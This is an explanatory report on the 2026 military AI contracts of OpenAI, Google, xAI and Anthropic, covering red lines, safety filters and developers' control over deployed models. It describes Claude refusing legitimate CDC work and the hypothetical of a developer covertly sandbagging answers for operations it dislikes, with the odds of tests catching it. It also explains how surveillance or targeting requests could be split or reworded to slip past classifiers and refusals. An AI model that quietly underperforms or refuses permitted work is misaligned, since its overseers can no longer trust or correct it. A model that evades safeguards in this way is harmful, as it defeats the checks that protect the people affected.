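OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government breaks it, but by then the misuse would already have happened. Papers from The Intercept's lawsuit suggest that the classified deal amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Tillipman explains that the usual law on contract disputes does not cover agreements of that type, so the parties have to negotiate their own procedures. OpenAI's other remedies therefore probably depend on unpublished terms.

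### Profiling Americans from purchased data

In the earlier example, an agency wants to profile a million Americans from purchased location records. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency should not have any access to OpenAI's model under this agreement, so the example here assumes that the buyer is a combatant command.

Under the February wording, the command had a good chance of prevailing. It could argue that records anyone can buy are not private, and that its internal procedures keep the monitoring from being "unconstrained". The March wording makes this much harder because a request to profile all million owners looks like deliberate monitoring with purchased data, which the second clause specifically mentions.

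A more careful request might still succeed. The command could ask which phones had been near a suspected foreign agent, and who owned them. The request would target a foreigner, but the results would also include Americans. After a few thousand such requests, the command would have files on many Americans, though officially it had never set out to monitor any of them.

The safety stack could catch this even if the contract does not clearly forbid it. Giving his personal opinion of the deal in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak argued that safeguards do not have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because of its scale. A program that makes a million requests gives a classifier a million chances to detect it. This argument is good for the crude version of the program but weaker for the careful one, because each request resembles ordinary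 counterintelligence and the classifier may not have the data to tell which phones belong to Americans.

### Passing a target to a weapon

Neither the published contract nor OpenAI's red line forbids using OpenAI's model to analyze drone video and list vehicles to attack, as long as an officer approves every target. Barak acknowledged that OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets. He called this "a very heavy burden" and wanted extensive safety and reliability testing first.

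If the model instead sends the coordinates straight to a missile battery that fires without anyone's approval, this use crosses OpenAI's stated red line. The contract forbids it only if a law or policy requires human control of that weapon. Senior officials might approve such a system under Directive 3000.09 if commanders had exercised enough judgment about where and when to use it. The Pentagon could also argue that the model only supplied coordinates and that other software directed the weapon.

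OpenAI responds that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. Barak similarly wrote that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they can evade jamming, so a drone that depended on a distant data center would make little sense. This is true of a drone that has to find its own target after losing contact, but a missile battery with a working connection can receive its target from the cloud, and the missile itself does not need a language model. In that case, OpenAI would have to rely on its safety stack to detect the request and on the Pentagon to accept the refusal.

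### "Safety theater"

Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" in the memo that later leaked. He sent the 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder. TechRadar reported that he thought OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and doubted its talk of a "safety layer" and its acceptance of "all lawful use". In his view, OpenAI cared mostly about "placating employees", while Anthropic wanted to prevent abuses. Fortune noted that the memo annoyed several people who had largely sided with Anthropic.

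He apparently wrote it within hours of the deal, before the March amendments, so he was criticizing the earlier, weaker surveillance wording. The charge still fits the weapons clause quite well, because OpenAI advertised an unconditional ban but published a conditional one. It fits the March clauses less well, because they name a lawful practice and appear to forbid it.

OpenAI made its own criticism of Anthropic in a blog post, which accused other AI labs of reducing or removing their safety guardrails for national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi objected that Anthropic's classified system also had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor its use. But the California court's findings about Claude Gov's monitoring later supported OpenAI on this point.

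That does not prove that OpenAI's safeguards work. The company wrote that it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans under the deal. Barak was more cautious, saying it was too soon to "declare victory" and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built, not the contract language. He wanted developers to measure and report the risk of AI-enabled mass surveillance, as they do for bioweapons. He also considered it essential that OpenAI deploy gradually, starting with the least risky work, as Altman had promised.

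Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, saw two unflattering explanations for the gap between OpenAI's claims and its published text. He told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. The second explanation is quite plausible because the two sides finished the deal in a hurry, and the misunderstanding could go unnoticed until they disagreed about a real operation. Rozenshtein thought only the full contract would settle the matter.

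### The contract papers released in September

Some of that contract became public in September 2026, when The Intercept published records from its lawsuit. In one document, an updated version of the 2025 prototype agreement, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the update that day, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

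OpenAI and the Pentagon both denied this. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document was apparently an early draft and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI.

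If Evans is right, OpenAI successfully defended its safeguards in at least one negotiation. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI promised to keep refusals low while telling the public that it had full control of its safety stack. Keeping that promise would not necessarily breach the red lines, since a model could refuse only the forbidden uses, but it would pressure OpenAI to block as little as possible. Either way, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from the model as well as fewer contractual restrictions.

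Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement still contained all three red lines. By then, the Pentagon had also announced classified-network agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies on May 1 (DefenseScoop, 2026). It is unclear whether that announcement changed OpenAI's terms.

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract papers. That section might explain what OpenAI can see and whether it can block a lawful request.

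## What terms did Google, xAI and other suppliers accept?

OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its classified agreement, but Google and xAI have published nothing from theirs. Most of what the public knows about Google's terms comes from an April article in The Information, a technology news site, which quoted parts of the contract. The public knows even less about xAI's terms. As of early September, the government had not produced Google's or xAI's agreement for classified networks in The Intercept's lawsuit.

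### xAI's agreement

xAI signed first. By February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, the company had agreed to put Grok on classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Claude had been the only model on those systems until then, so the agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative just as it was threatening to drop Anthropic. It was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude, though, and defense officials admitted that the switch would be very difficult.

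No report describes any limit that xAI kept, and the company did not answer Axios's questions. It may have negotiated undisclosed terms, but it does not seem to have been avoiding weapons work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI and OpenAI were the only frontier developers bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's bid was limited to turning spoken commands into digital instructions and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection.

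By June, the military was using Grok in Project Maven, its AI-assisted targeting program. The government revealed this in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had brought against xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centers. The Justice Department argued that cutting off the power would threaten national security, and filed a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley wrote that Maven's software had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, and praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible.

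His figure of 2,000 targets covers the whole Maven system, which originally ran on Claude, so it does not show how much Grok contributed. The government also had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance in a case about keeping xAI's data center running.

### Doubts about Grok

Other parts of the government were less enthusiastic. The General Services Administration runs USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models. The agency had kept Grok off the site largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Officials were then told to add xAI's logo to the site and did so, but Grok remained unavailable there.

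In her March letter to Hegseth, Warren cited reports that the National Security Agency had also raised concerns after a classified review. She listed some of the worst outputs Grok had given the public, including sexual images of children and advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. Musk has said he is committed to preventing child exploitation, and xAI limited its image tools to paying customers in January.

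These failures are alarming, but they are not direct evidence of how Grok performs on intelligence reports. The reported weakness to data poisoning matters more for targeting, because an enemy could try to exploit it. An "any lawful use" clause solves neither problem, because it only settles what the Pentagon may do with a model. The Pentagon still has to find out whether the model does it well. The department had objected to Claude because it might refuse a lawful request, while critics of Grok worried that it would comply with requests it should refuse.

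### Google's "should not"

Google signed its agreement on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A company spokesperson said the agreement amended Google's existing contract with the Pentagon. It lets the department use Gemini models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

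One sentence of the contract covers domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. In the reported text, the parties agree that the system is not meant for these uses and "should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control". Reuters could not verify this wording, according to The Jerusalem Post. But a source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" deal to Axios, and Google's public statement closely resembles the leaked sentence.

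The sentence probably does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" is different from "shall not" or "will not" and "imposes no enforceable obligation". The sentence would be hard to use in court against a commander who ignored it, but it may still help Google as a record of what both sides expected if the company ever wants to renegotiate or leave.

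Even as a statement of intent, the sentence is vague. The closing phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Google and the Pentagon have not expressed disapproval of mass surveillance that someone supervises. "Appropriate" oversight is also close to the standard in Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack. However, the sentence mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not, so Google's wording would be stricter on that point if it were binding.

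Another clause gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Altman had told OpenAI's staff much the same thing, and Amodei had also accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But the clause matters more in Google's contract because the reported text doesn't forbid any lawful use.

### Filters that the customer can change

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock reads the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. OpenAI's published text leaves open whether it would have to do the same.

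Some adjustment is reasonable, since filters designed for the public might block a bomb disposal team's question about explosives. For similar reasons, Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less. But Anthropic decided for itself which refusals to remove, while Google appears to have promised to make the changes its customer wants.

In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google called its approach responsible because it was providing "API access to our commercial models" on standard industry terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The company running the model can usually inspect those requests, so API access may sound like a safeguard.

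That is probably misleading for classified work, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and opposed the deal from inside the company. He guesses that Google installs servers in a secure government data center with no connection to Google's own data centers. He had not seen the arrangement, but his guess fits the isolation that classified networks require. If he is right, Google cannot see or block the Pentagon's requests.

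In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, as Tom's Hardware noted. Turner gave the company credit for this but did not think such a review could work under the April agreement. In a drone contest, Google knows in advance what the Pentagon wants to build, but under an "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon can choose a use later without telling the company, which leaves its reviewers nothing to assess.

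### The protest inside Google

Google employees had tried for months to prevent the agreement. More than 250 people at DeepMind signed a petition, organized by Turner, that asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight for limits. Dean had written in February that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, and he later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March that Google employees' signatures on that brief had made some officials more reluctant to rely on the company, because they remembered its withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018.

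Turner also spent his vacation days drafting 25 pages of rules for such contracts. His draft would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing missile defense. A review body would have advised on each contract, and a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any decision to override its advice. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy employees evaluate the draft. By Turner's account, they never did. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have declined the deal.

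On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter urging him to refuse classified work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". By asking Google to refuse all classified work, the signers went further than Anthropic had. Turner signed the letter but did not think a ban on all classified contracts was the right line to draw, only that it was better than drawing no line.

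Google employees learned of the deal from the news. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon. The closest thing to an announcement was a newsletter item in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, expressed strong support for an emerging consensus on "lawful use of AI" but did not mention a contract. A later memo to staff said that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

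*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but this was not enough to repeat the success of 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven blamed layoffs, which make people afraid of losing their jobs, and the closure of internal mailing lists and a social network that staff had once used to organize. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. By April 2026, Google's managers had also seen what happened to Anthropic, whereas no one had threatened to blacklist Google in 2018 if it left Project Maven.

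Several people resigned over the deal, including Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer's criticism of management gave *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) its title. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped working the day after the announcement, used up her sick leave and vacation, and resigned in October. She also objected to Google's work for Israel's military, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Dean left in August, but Turner acknowledged that no public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

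Hassabis defended Google's position by arguing that it has to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. He also said that the company's AI principles had not changed and that it still weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. This is hard to reconcile with Google's removal of its weapons and surveillance pledges in 2025. His argument about democratic values is stronger, but it supports working with the Pentagon in general and does not explain why Google accepted a restriction with no force.

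### Eight suppliers on May 1

Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense reported. Anthropic was missing because of the dispute over its usage restrictions (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

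The eight companies do different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud data centers that can also run other developers' models. Nvidia designs the chips that most large models run on, and publishes models of its own. Reflection is a startup that had not released a model by July. That month, Warren asked Hegseth why he had chosen it and whether anyone had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr.

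The department said all eight suppliers accepted "lawful operational use". Microsoft had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so it evidently saw no contradiction between opposing the blacklisting and selling on the Pentagon's terms. The cloud companies' acceptance also has a practical effect, because a data center operator can set its own rules for how customers use the models it hosts. The Pentagon presumably did not want to remove a developer's restrictions and still face Amazon's.

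Stanley said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. The Pentagon had just discovered how much it relied on Claude, so this was a sensible reason to sign up several suppliers. Officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited. Warren asked whether all eight contracts were identical, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. The answers could also change what the public knows about Google's terms, since the May agreement may have replaced or supplemented the wording Google accepted in April.

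### Models that the Pentagon can keep

A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the billions of numbers that make it up, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. Nvidia already releases models this way, and Reflection has said it intends to. The Pentagon has not said whether it will use open-weight models under the May agreements, but such models would give it most of what it wanted from Anthropic without a negotiation.

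If the department downloads an open-weight model and copies it to a classified network, the developer cannot see the requests, withdraw the model or update it. If the model refuses to help plan a strike, the department's engineers can train it on examples of the answers they want until it stops refusing. The license may still forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover a violation on a secret network and sue. Many licenses contain few such restrictions. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 under a license that permits almost any use, so the Pentagon could run those models without being bound by the red lines in OpenAI's classified contract.

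Open weights would also remove Michael's fear that a supplier might quietly add a restriction to the next version, because the department could keep the old one indefinitely. But the model would still be hard to inspect, and its original training might have left biases or hidden behavior that later training does not remove. The department would also become responsible for testing and maintenance that a vendor normally helps with.

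The developer of a closed model has bargaining power only if the Pentagon needs that model. The Pentagon can refuse the developer's terms and lose little if an open-weight model is nearly as good, but it may still have to negotiate, as it did for three months with Anthropic, if the best models remain closed.

### How far apart are the four developers?

| | Anthropic's last known offer | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
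|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lawful uses except the two red lines | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful governmental purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, with an exception for missile defense and similar uses | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight | No limit reported |
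| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, including analysis of purchased bulk data; the National Security Agency could analyze FISA material | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance | No limit reported |
| Safety filters | Anthropic trains the model but cannot monitor or block its use | OpenAI says it has full control | Google must help adjust them on request | Unknown |
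| Deployment | Classified networks, through other companies | Classified networks, cloud only | Classified networks, by API | Classified systems, including Project Maven |
| Text | Unpublished; described in court papers and the press | Partly published | Reported only | Neither published nor quoted in the press |

The terms differ most on surveillance, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's are stricter than Google's and xAI's. Using the models to profile a million Americans from purchased phone records would have broken Anthropic's terms, and would probably break OpenAI's March wording if the profiling was deliberate. Google's contract discourages such profiling but doesn't forbid it, and no known term in xAI's agreement addresses it.

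Anthropic's weapons terms were stricter than the other suppliers'. They would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to pick targets for a missile battery that fires without human approval, unless the battery was for missile defense. OpenAI's clause prohibits such use only if law or policy already requires human control, so it may add as little to existing law as Google's does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at the University of Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, but that judgment fits the surveillance wording and the filters better than the weapons clause. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances, according to Nolan.

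Anthropic asked for the strongest promises, but OpenAI may be best able to stop a forbidden use in practice, provided the Pentagon tolerates its filters. Google has neither promises as strong as those Anthropic sought nor OpenAI's means of stopping forbidden uses.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all say publicly that they oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and only the contract language shows how much less Google secured. The draft Anthropic was still negotiating in early March remains unpublished, so its position may have been closer to OpenAI's than the table suggests.

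## Can a developer's terms restrain military use once a model is deployed?

In April 2026 Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could not control how the military used Claude. Once the Pentagon had deployed the model, the company had no access to it and no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026). Anthropic said this to show that it was not a security risk, but its lack of access also meant that the Pentagon could have crossed either red line without the company finding out.

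Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California took most of its findings about deployed models from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the evidence is good because the government runs the systems and did not contradict his declaration.

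### Who would notice a breach?

Suppose a military command uses Claude, inside a prime contractor's software, to profile Americans from purchased phone records. Anthropic's terms forbade this, but the company would not see the prompts or the profiles. The monitor on Claude Gov might give the prompts high risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see those either, so the monitor mostly helps the customer check its own use.

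The prime contractor can better see how the model is used, because its engineers may work with the users every day. It also agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, but it has much more to lose by offending the Pentagon than by disappointing the supplier of one component. When an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's role in an operation, Palantir reportedly told the Pentagon about the question.

Inspectors general and congressional committees would probably not help much. They look mainly for illegality, waste and abuse, but the two red lines mattered because they also ruled out some lawful uses. An analyst who told Anthropic about a lawful program on a classified network could be prosecuted for revealing secrets.

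Anthropic could still ask customers about compliance, because its conditions for resellers require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for that information. The executive's question is the only publicly known case in which someone at the company asked about a particular operation. Michael later cited it as a reason to blacklist Anthropic, so other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

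### What could Anthropic do about it?

When the Pentagon gets Claude through Palantir, the Pentagon's contract is with Palantir. A subcontractor generally cannot sue the government under another company's contract, so if Anthropic learned of a breach, it would have to bring its complaint against Palantir, its own business partner. Palantir might have done nothing except pass the model on to a customer that misused it.

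The legal remedies are also a poor match for the harm. When the federal government breaks a contract, courts generally award money and rarely order it to stop. A similar rule applies when the government, or a contractor acting for it, uses a patented or copyrighted work without permission. Anthropic would have trouble proving a financial loss, since the customer had paid for the model. The harm would have fallen on the people in the files, who have no rights under the contract.

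Secrecy could stop a case altogether. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to resolve a dispute worth more than a billion dollars over a canceled stealth aircraft, and left both sides where they stood, because deciding it would have exposed military secrets. A lawsuit about what an analyst typed into Claude on a classified network could easily end the same way.

Anthropic could also end the license, but the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's network would keep working. Anthropic's only strong threat would be to withhold the next version. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, so this would matter, but it would take months to have much effect and would deny the upgrade to every permitted use as well as the forbidden one. It would also alarm the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the designation partly because of a closely related power, Anthropic's control over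 how it trains each new version.

The contract terms therefore depended heavily on the Pentagon's good faith, but they still had some value. Large organizations often follow rules that nobody can enforce against them, and a military lawyer who finds a clear prohibition in a license may well advise a commander to respect it. Pentagon officials probably would not have spent three months arguing over a few phrases if they had planned to ignore them.

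### Running the model or handing it over

A developer has much more control when it runs the model itself and the customer only sends requests than when someone else runs it. Anthropic has sold Claude under both arrangements, and can intervene only on the commercial version, which it runs itself.

| What the developer can do | Cloud service it runs itself | Copy on an isolated classified network |
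|---|---|---|
| Read the prompts | Yes, if the contract and security rules allow it | No |
| Block a request | Yes, with filters | Only if it has trained the model to refuse |
| Fix a safeguard that users have learned to evade | Quickly | Only in a new version, if the customer installs it |
| Cut off a customer | Immediately | No, but it can withhold new versions |

A developer's control over a deployed model depends mainly on who operates the computers it runs on. Classified networks can have their own clouds, and a developer may have no more access to a model in a cloud that Amazon or the government runs than to one on a server in a locked room. OpenAI says it keeps control of the safeguards on its classified cloud service, which would make its position closer to that of a developer running its own computers, but the public cannot verify this.

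Even a developer that can read every prompt may not know what the customer is using the model for. A request to sort vehicles by type could come from a traffic study or a military unit planning strikes, and the developer might never see how the answer is used. Its reviewers would also need security clearances to read classified prompts.

The Pentagon has good reason to prefer its own copy of a model, because a developer that controls access could block a permitted request by mistake or cut off the military during a war. Michael's original accusation, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, was wrong about the copies on the Pentagon's systems. It would have been more reasonable if Anthropic had been running Claude for the Pentagon as a remote service. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, so the government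 is pushing its suppliers toward arrangements that give them little control.

### The refusals at the CDC

Trained refusals are the only limit that stays with the model wherever it is deployed. They work even on an isolated network with no connection to the developer, and they don't depend on the contractor's cooperation. The best-documented case of a trained refusal obstructing a government user occurred at the CDC in 2025.

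The District Court did not describe the prompts that the commercial version of Claude refused at the agency. Disease experts have reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, so the model may have refused legitimate requests that resembled weapons work. Anthropic helped the agency get around these refusals, but this evidently took some time, since an email from the negotiations with Michael, which began in December, described the problem as "now almost resolved".

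Michael raised the incident in both of his court declarations, and government lawyers returned to it repeatedly. It shows that a developer's training can get in the way of lawful government work, but it is poor evidence of sabotage because Claude refused openly, so the users knew something was wrong and could complain. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence. Anthropic said its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, aside from the argument over usage restrictions.

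Anthropic cannot patch a deployed copy of Claude. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then has to test. If Claude wrongly refused an urgent military request on a classified network, users could rephrase the request or switch to another tool, but they could not expect a corrected model that day.

Refusals are also badly suited to enforcing the two red lines, because a prompt often doesn't show whether the user is crossing one. The D.C. Circuit quoted a description of how Claude could run a weapon by identifying an object as a military target, determining that "engagement criteria are satisfied", and launching a strike. A contractor's software could split this into separate requests to classify whether a picture shows a radar truck, check a list of conditions, and convert a decision into a command. None of these requests would have to show whether an officer approves the strike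 between steps.

Claude can refuse a request to "track these million Americans", but it may not recognize a surveillance program if it receives one phone's records at a time, without the owner's nationality. Training a model to refuse anything that might be part of such a program would also stop it from doing ordinary intelligence work, which Anthropic wanted to allow.

Claude's training in values such as privacy might lead it to refuse some surveillance tasks. But Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often, and a determined user can usually try several versions of a request. If users found wording that avoided a refusal, Anthropic would not see it and could not fix the copy they already had. Refusals can make misuse less convenient and may make an uneasy analyst stop and think, but they cannot reliably enforce either restriction.

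### Could a developer hide a limit in advance?

The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own rules into a model before delivering it, which would not require access to the classified network. Such a model might refuse to plan certain strikes or, more subtly, give slightly worse answers on operations that Anthropic disliked without ever refusing.

The Pentagon protects itself mainly through testing. According to the District Court, evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

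If the old model helped plan strikes and the new one openly refuses, such tests should easily catch the change, because testers give both models the same prompts. The department can then reject the new model and keep the old one.

A rare restriction would be much harder to find. If it affects one realistic prompt in 100,000, testers who try 10,000 randomly chosen prompts have only about a 10 percent chance of encountering it, and they would need about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance. These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble those in a real war and the testers recognize the problem when they see it. A restriction that appears only when the model detects a real operation might never show up in a test. If a restriction only makes an answer slightly worse, testers could mistake it for an ordinary error.

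The government was therefore right that testing cannot rule out a hidden limit. Judge Neomi Rao made a similar point at the May hearing when she called Claude "a fundamental black box," as quoted by Bloomberg Government. But the same argument applies to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT, as the government effectively conceded. Judge Lin added that many defense IT vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. She also found nothing in the Pentagon's record to explain why its own testing would miss a hidden bias. The government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of that testing in one of their briefs.

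There is no public evidence that Anthropic, or any other developer, has hidden such a limit in a model for the Pentagon. Doing so would be a reckless way to enforce a principle, because the company would have to predict which situations would matter in a future war, and a mistake could get soldiers or civilians killed. If the Pentagon discovered the restriction, the company would probably lose its government business and might face criminal charges. The company also could not tell the public what it had prevented.

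### What is known about Venezuela

The Pentagon has used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit's April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The excerpt refers only to "various military operations", without naming them or explaining what Claude did.

Axios reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela. Michael's own account, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, confirms only that a contractor used Claude for a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports identify that operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They are probably right, since neither side seems to have disputed them, but the lack of a dispute is weaker evidence than an official confirmation.

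Nobody has publicly established what Claude contributed. It could have summarized intercepted messages, translated documents, compared routes or done something much closer to the fighting. These uses differ a great deal morally, but they probably all had the same status under Anthropic's contract. Soldiers carried out the raid and its target was a foreign leader, so the known facts don't suggest either lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use.

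### What is known about the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran within hours of the February 27 announcements. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so the military entered the war with the model still on its networks.

The US military has confirmed that it used AI in the Iran war and has said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could refer to many systems. The Pentagon provided better evidence about Claude in September, when it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven targeting system. It had ordered the removal only in March, after the war began, so Claude was almost certainly part of Maven during the first strikes.

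This does not prove that Claude picked targets, because Maven also contains other software. Press reports have described a role for Claude in targeting, but the public does not know which suggestions came from which model or how often officers rejected them.

Anthropic's red line on weapons concerned those that select and attack targets without a person's involvement. It set no minimum for how much time or information that person needed. The 2,000 targets in 96 hours of strikes that the Pentagon credited to Maven average about one every three minutes. This does not show that anyone was careless, because several teams can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. But even if an officer had spent only a minute on each target, the restriction would apparently still have allowed it.

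The two restrictions Anthropic kept for the Pentagon did not cover the ways the military is known or likely to have used Claude. Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers, which forbid battlefield management and targeting software, would have covered far more of those uses.

The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in either forbidden use, and no public evidence contradicts this. But almost nobody outside the government could have noticed a violation, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

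### The Minab school strike

A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the most serious test of what the restrictions covered. Amnesty International called it an unlawful American attack and counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He added that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines.

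He appears to be right about the contract. If Claude had wrongly identified the school as a military building, and an officer had accepted the error and ordered the strike, a person would still have made the decision, so this would not have been lethal autonomous warfare. The surveillance restriction protected Americans. Neither clause limited how many civilians a strike might kill or covered a model giving bad advice to the person in charge.

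Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons because the models are unreliable, but an unreliable model can also mislead an officer who approves targets, particularly one who is tired, has little time and has seen the model get many earlier targets right. Human approval is still a protection, because a person may notice something the model missed, but it only works if that person checks the evidence. Anthropic's terms did not require this check, which is a problem for its own argument about weapons.

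An "any lawful use" clause might have covered the strike better, because if Amnesty is right that the attack was unlawful, the clause arguably would not have permitted the Pentagon to use a model for it. Whether it was unlawful depends on what the commanders knew and which precautions they took, since a tragic mistake does not always break the law of war. The Pentagon's lawyers would make the first judgment, using records that no supplier can see. Anthropic could not establish whether its model had been involved.

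## What did the dispute cost Anthropic, the Pentagon and other contractors?

Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California under oath that the blacklisting could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. It estimated that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue, according to the court. Those estimates assumed that the company could no longer do business with any federal agency or defense contractor, which never fully happened because Judge Lin blocked most of the government's actions a month after they began.

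### Anthropic's customers and investors

The first month showed some of what a lasting ban might have done. Contractors that had built Claude into government work began reviewing their dependence on it, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar worries.

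Startups that depend on military contracts reacted quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes Alexander Harstrick of the investment firm J2 Ventures, who said ten of its companies had backed away from Claude for defense work and were replacing it. They could still use it for other work.

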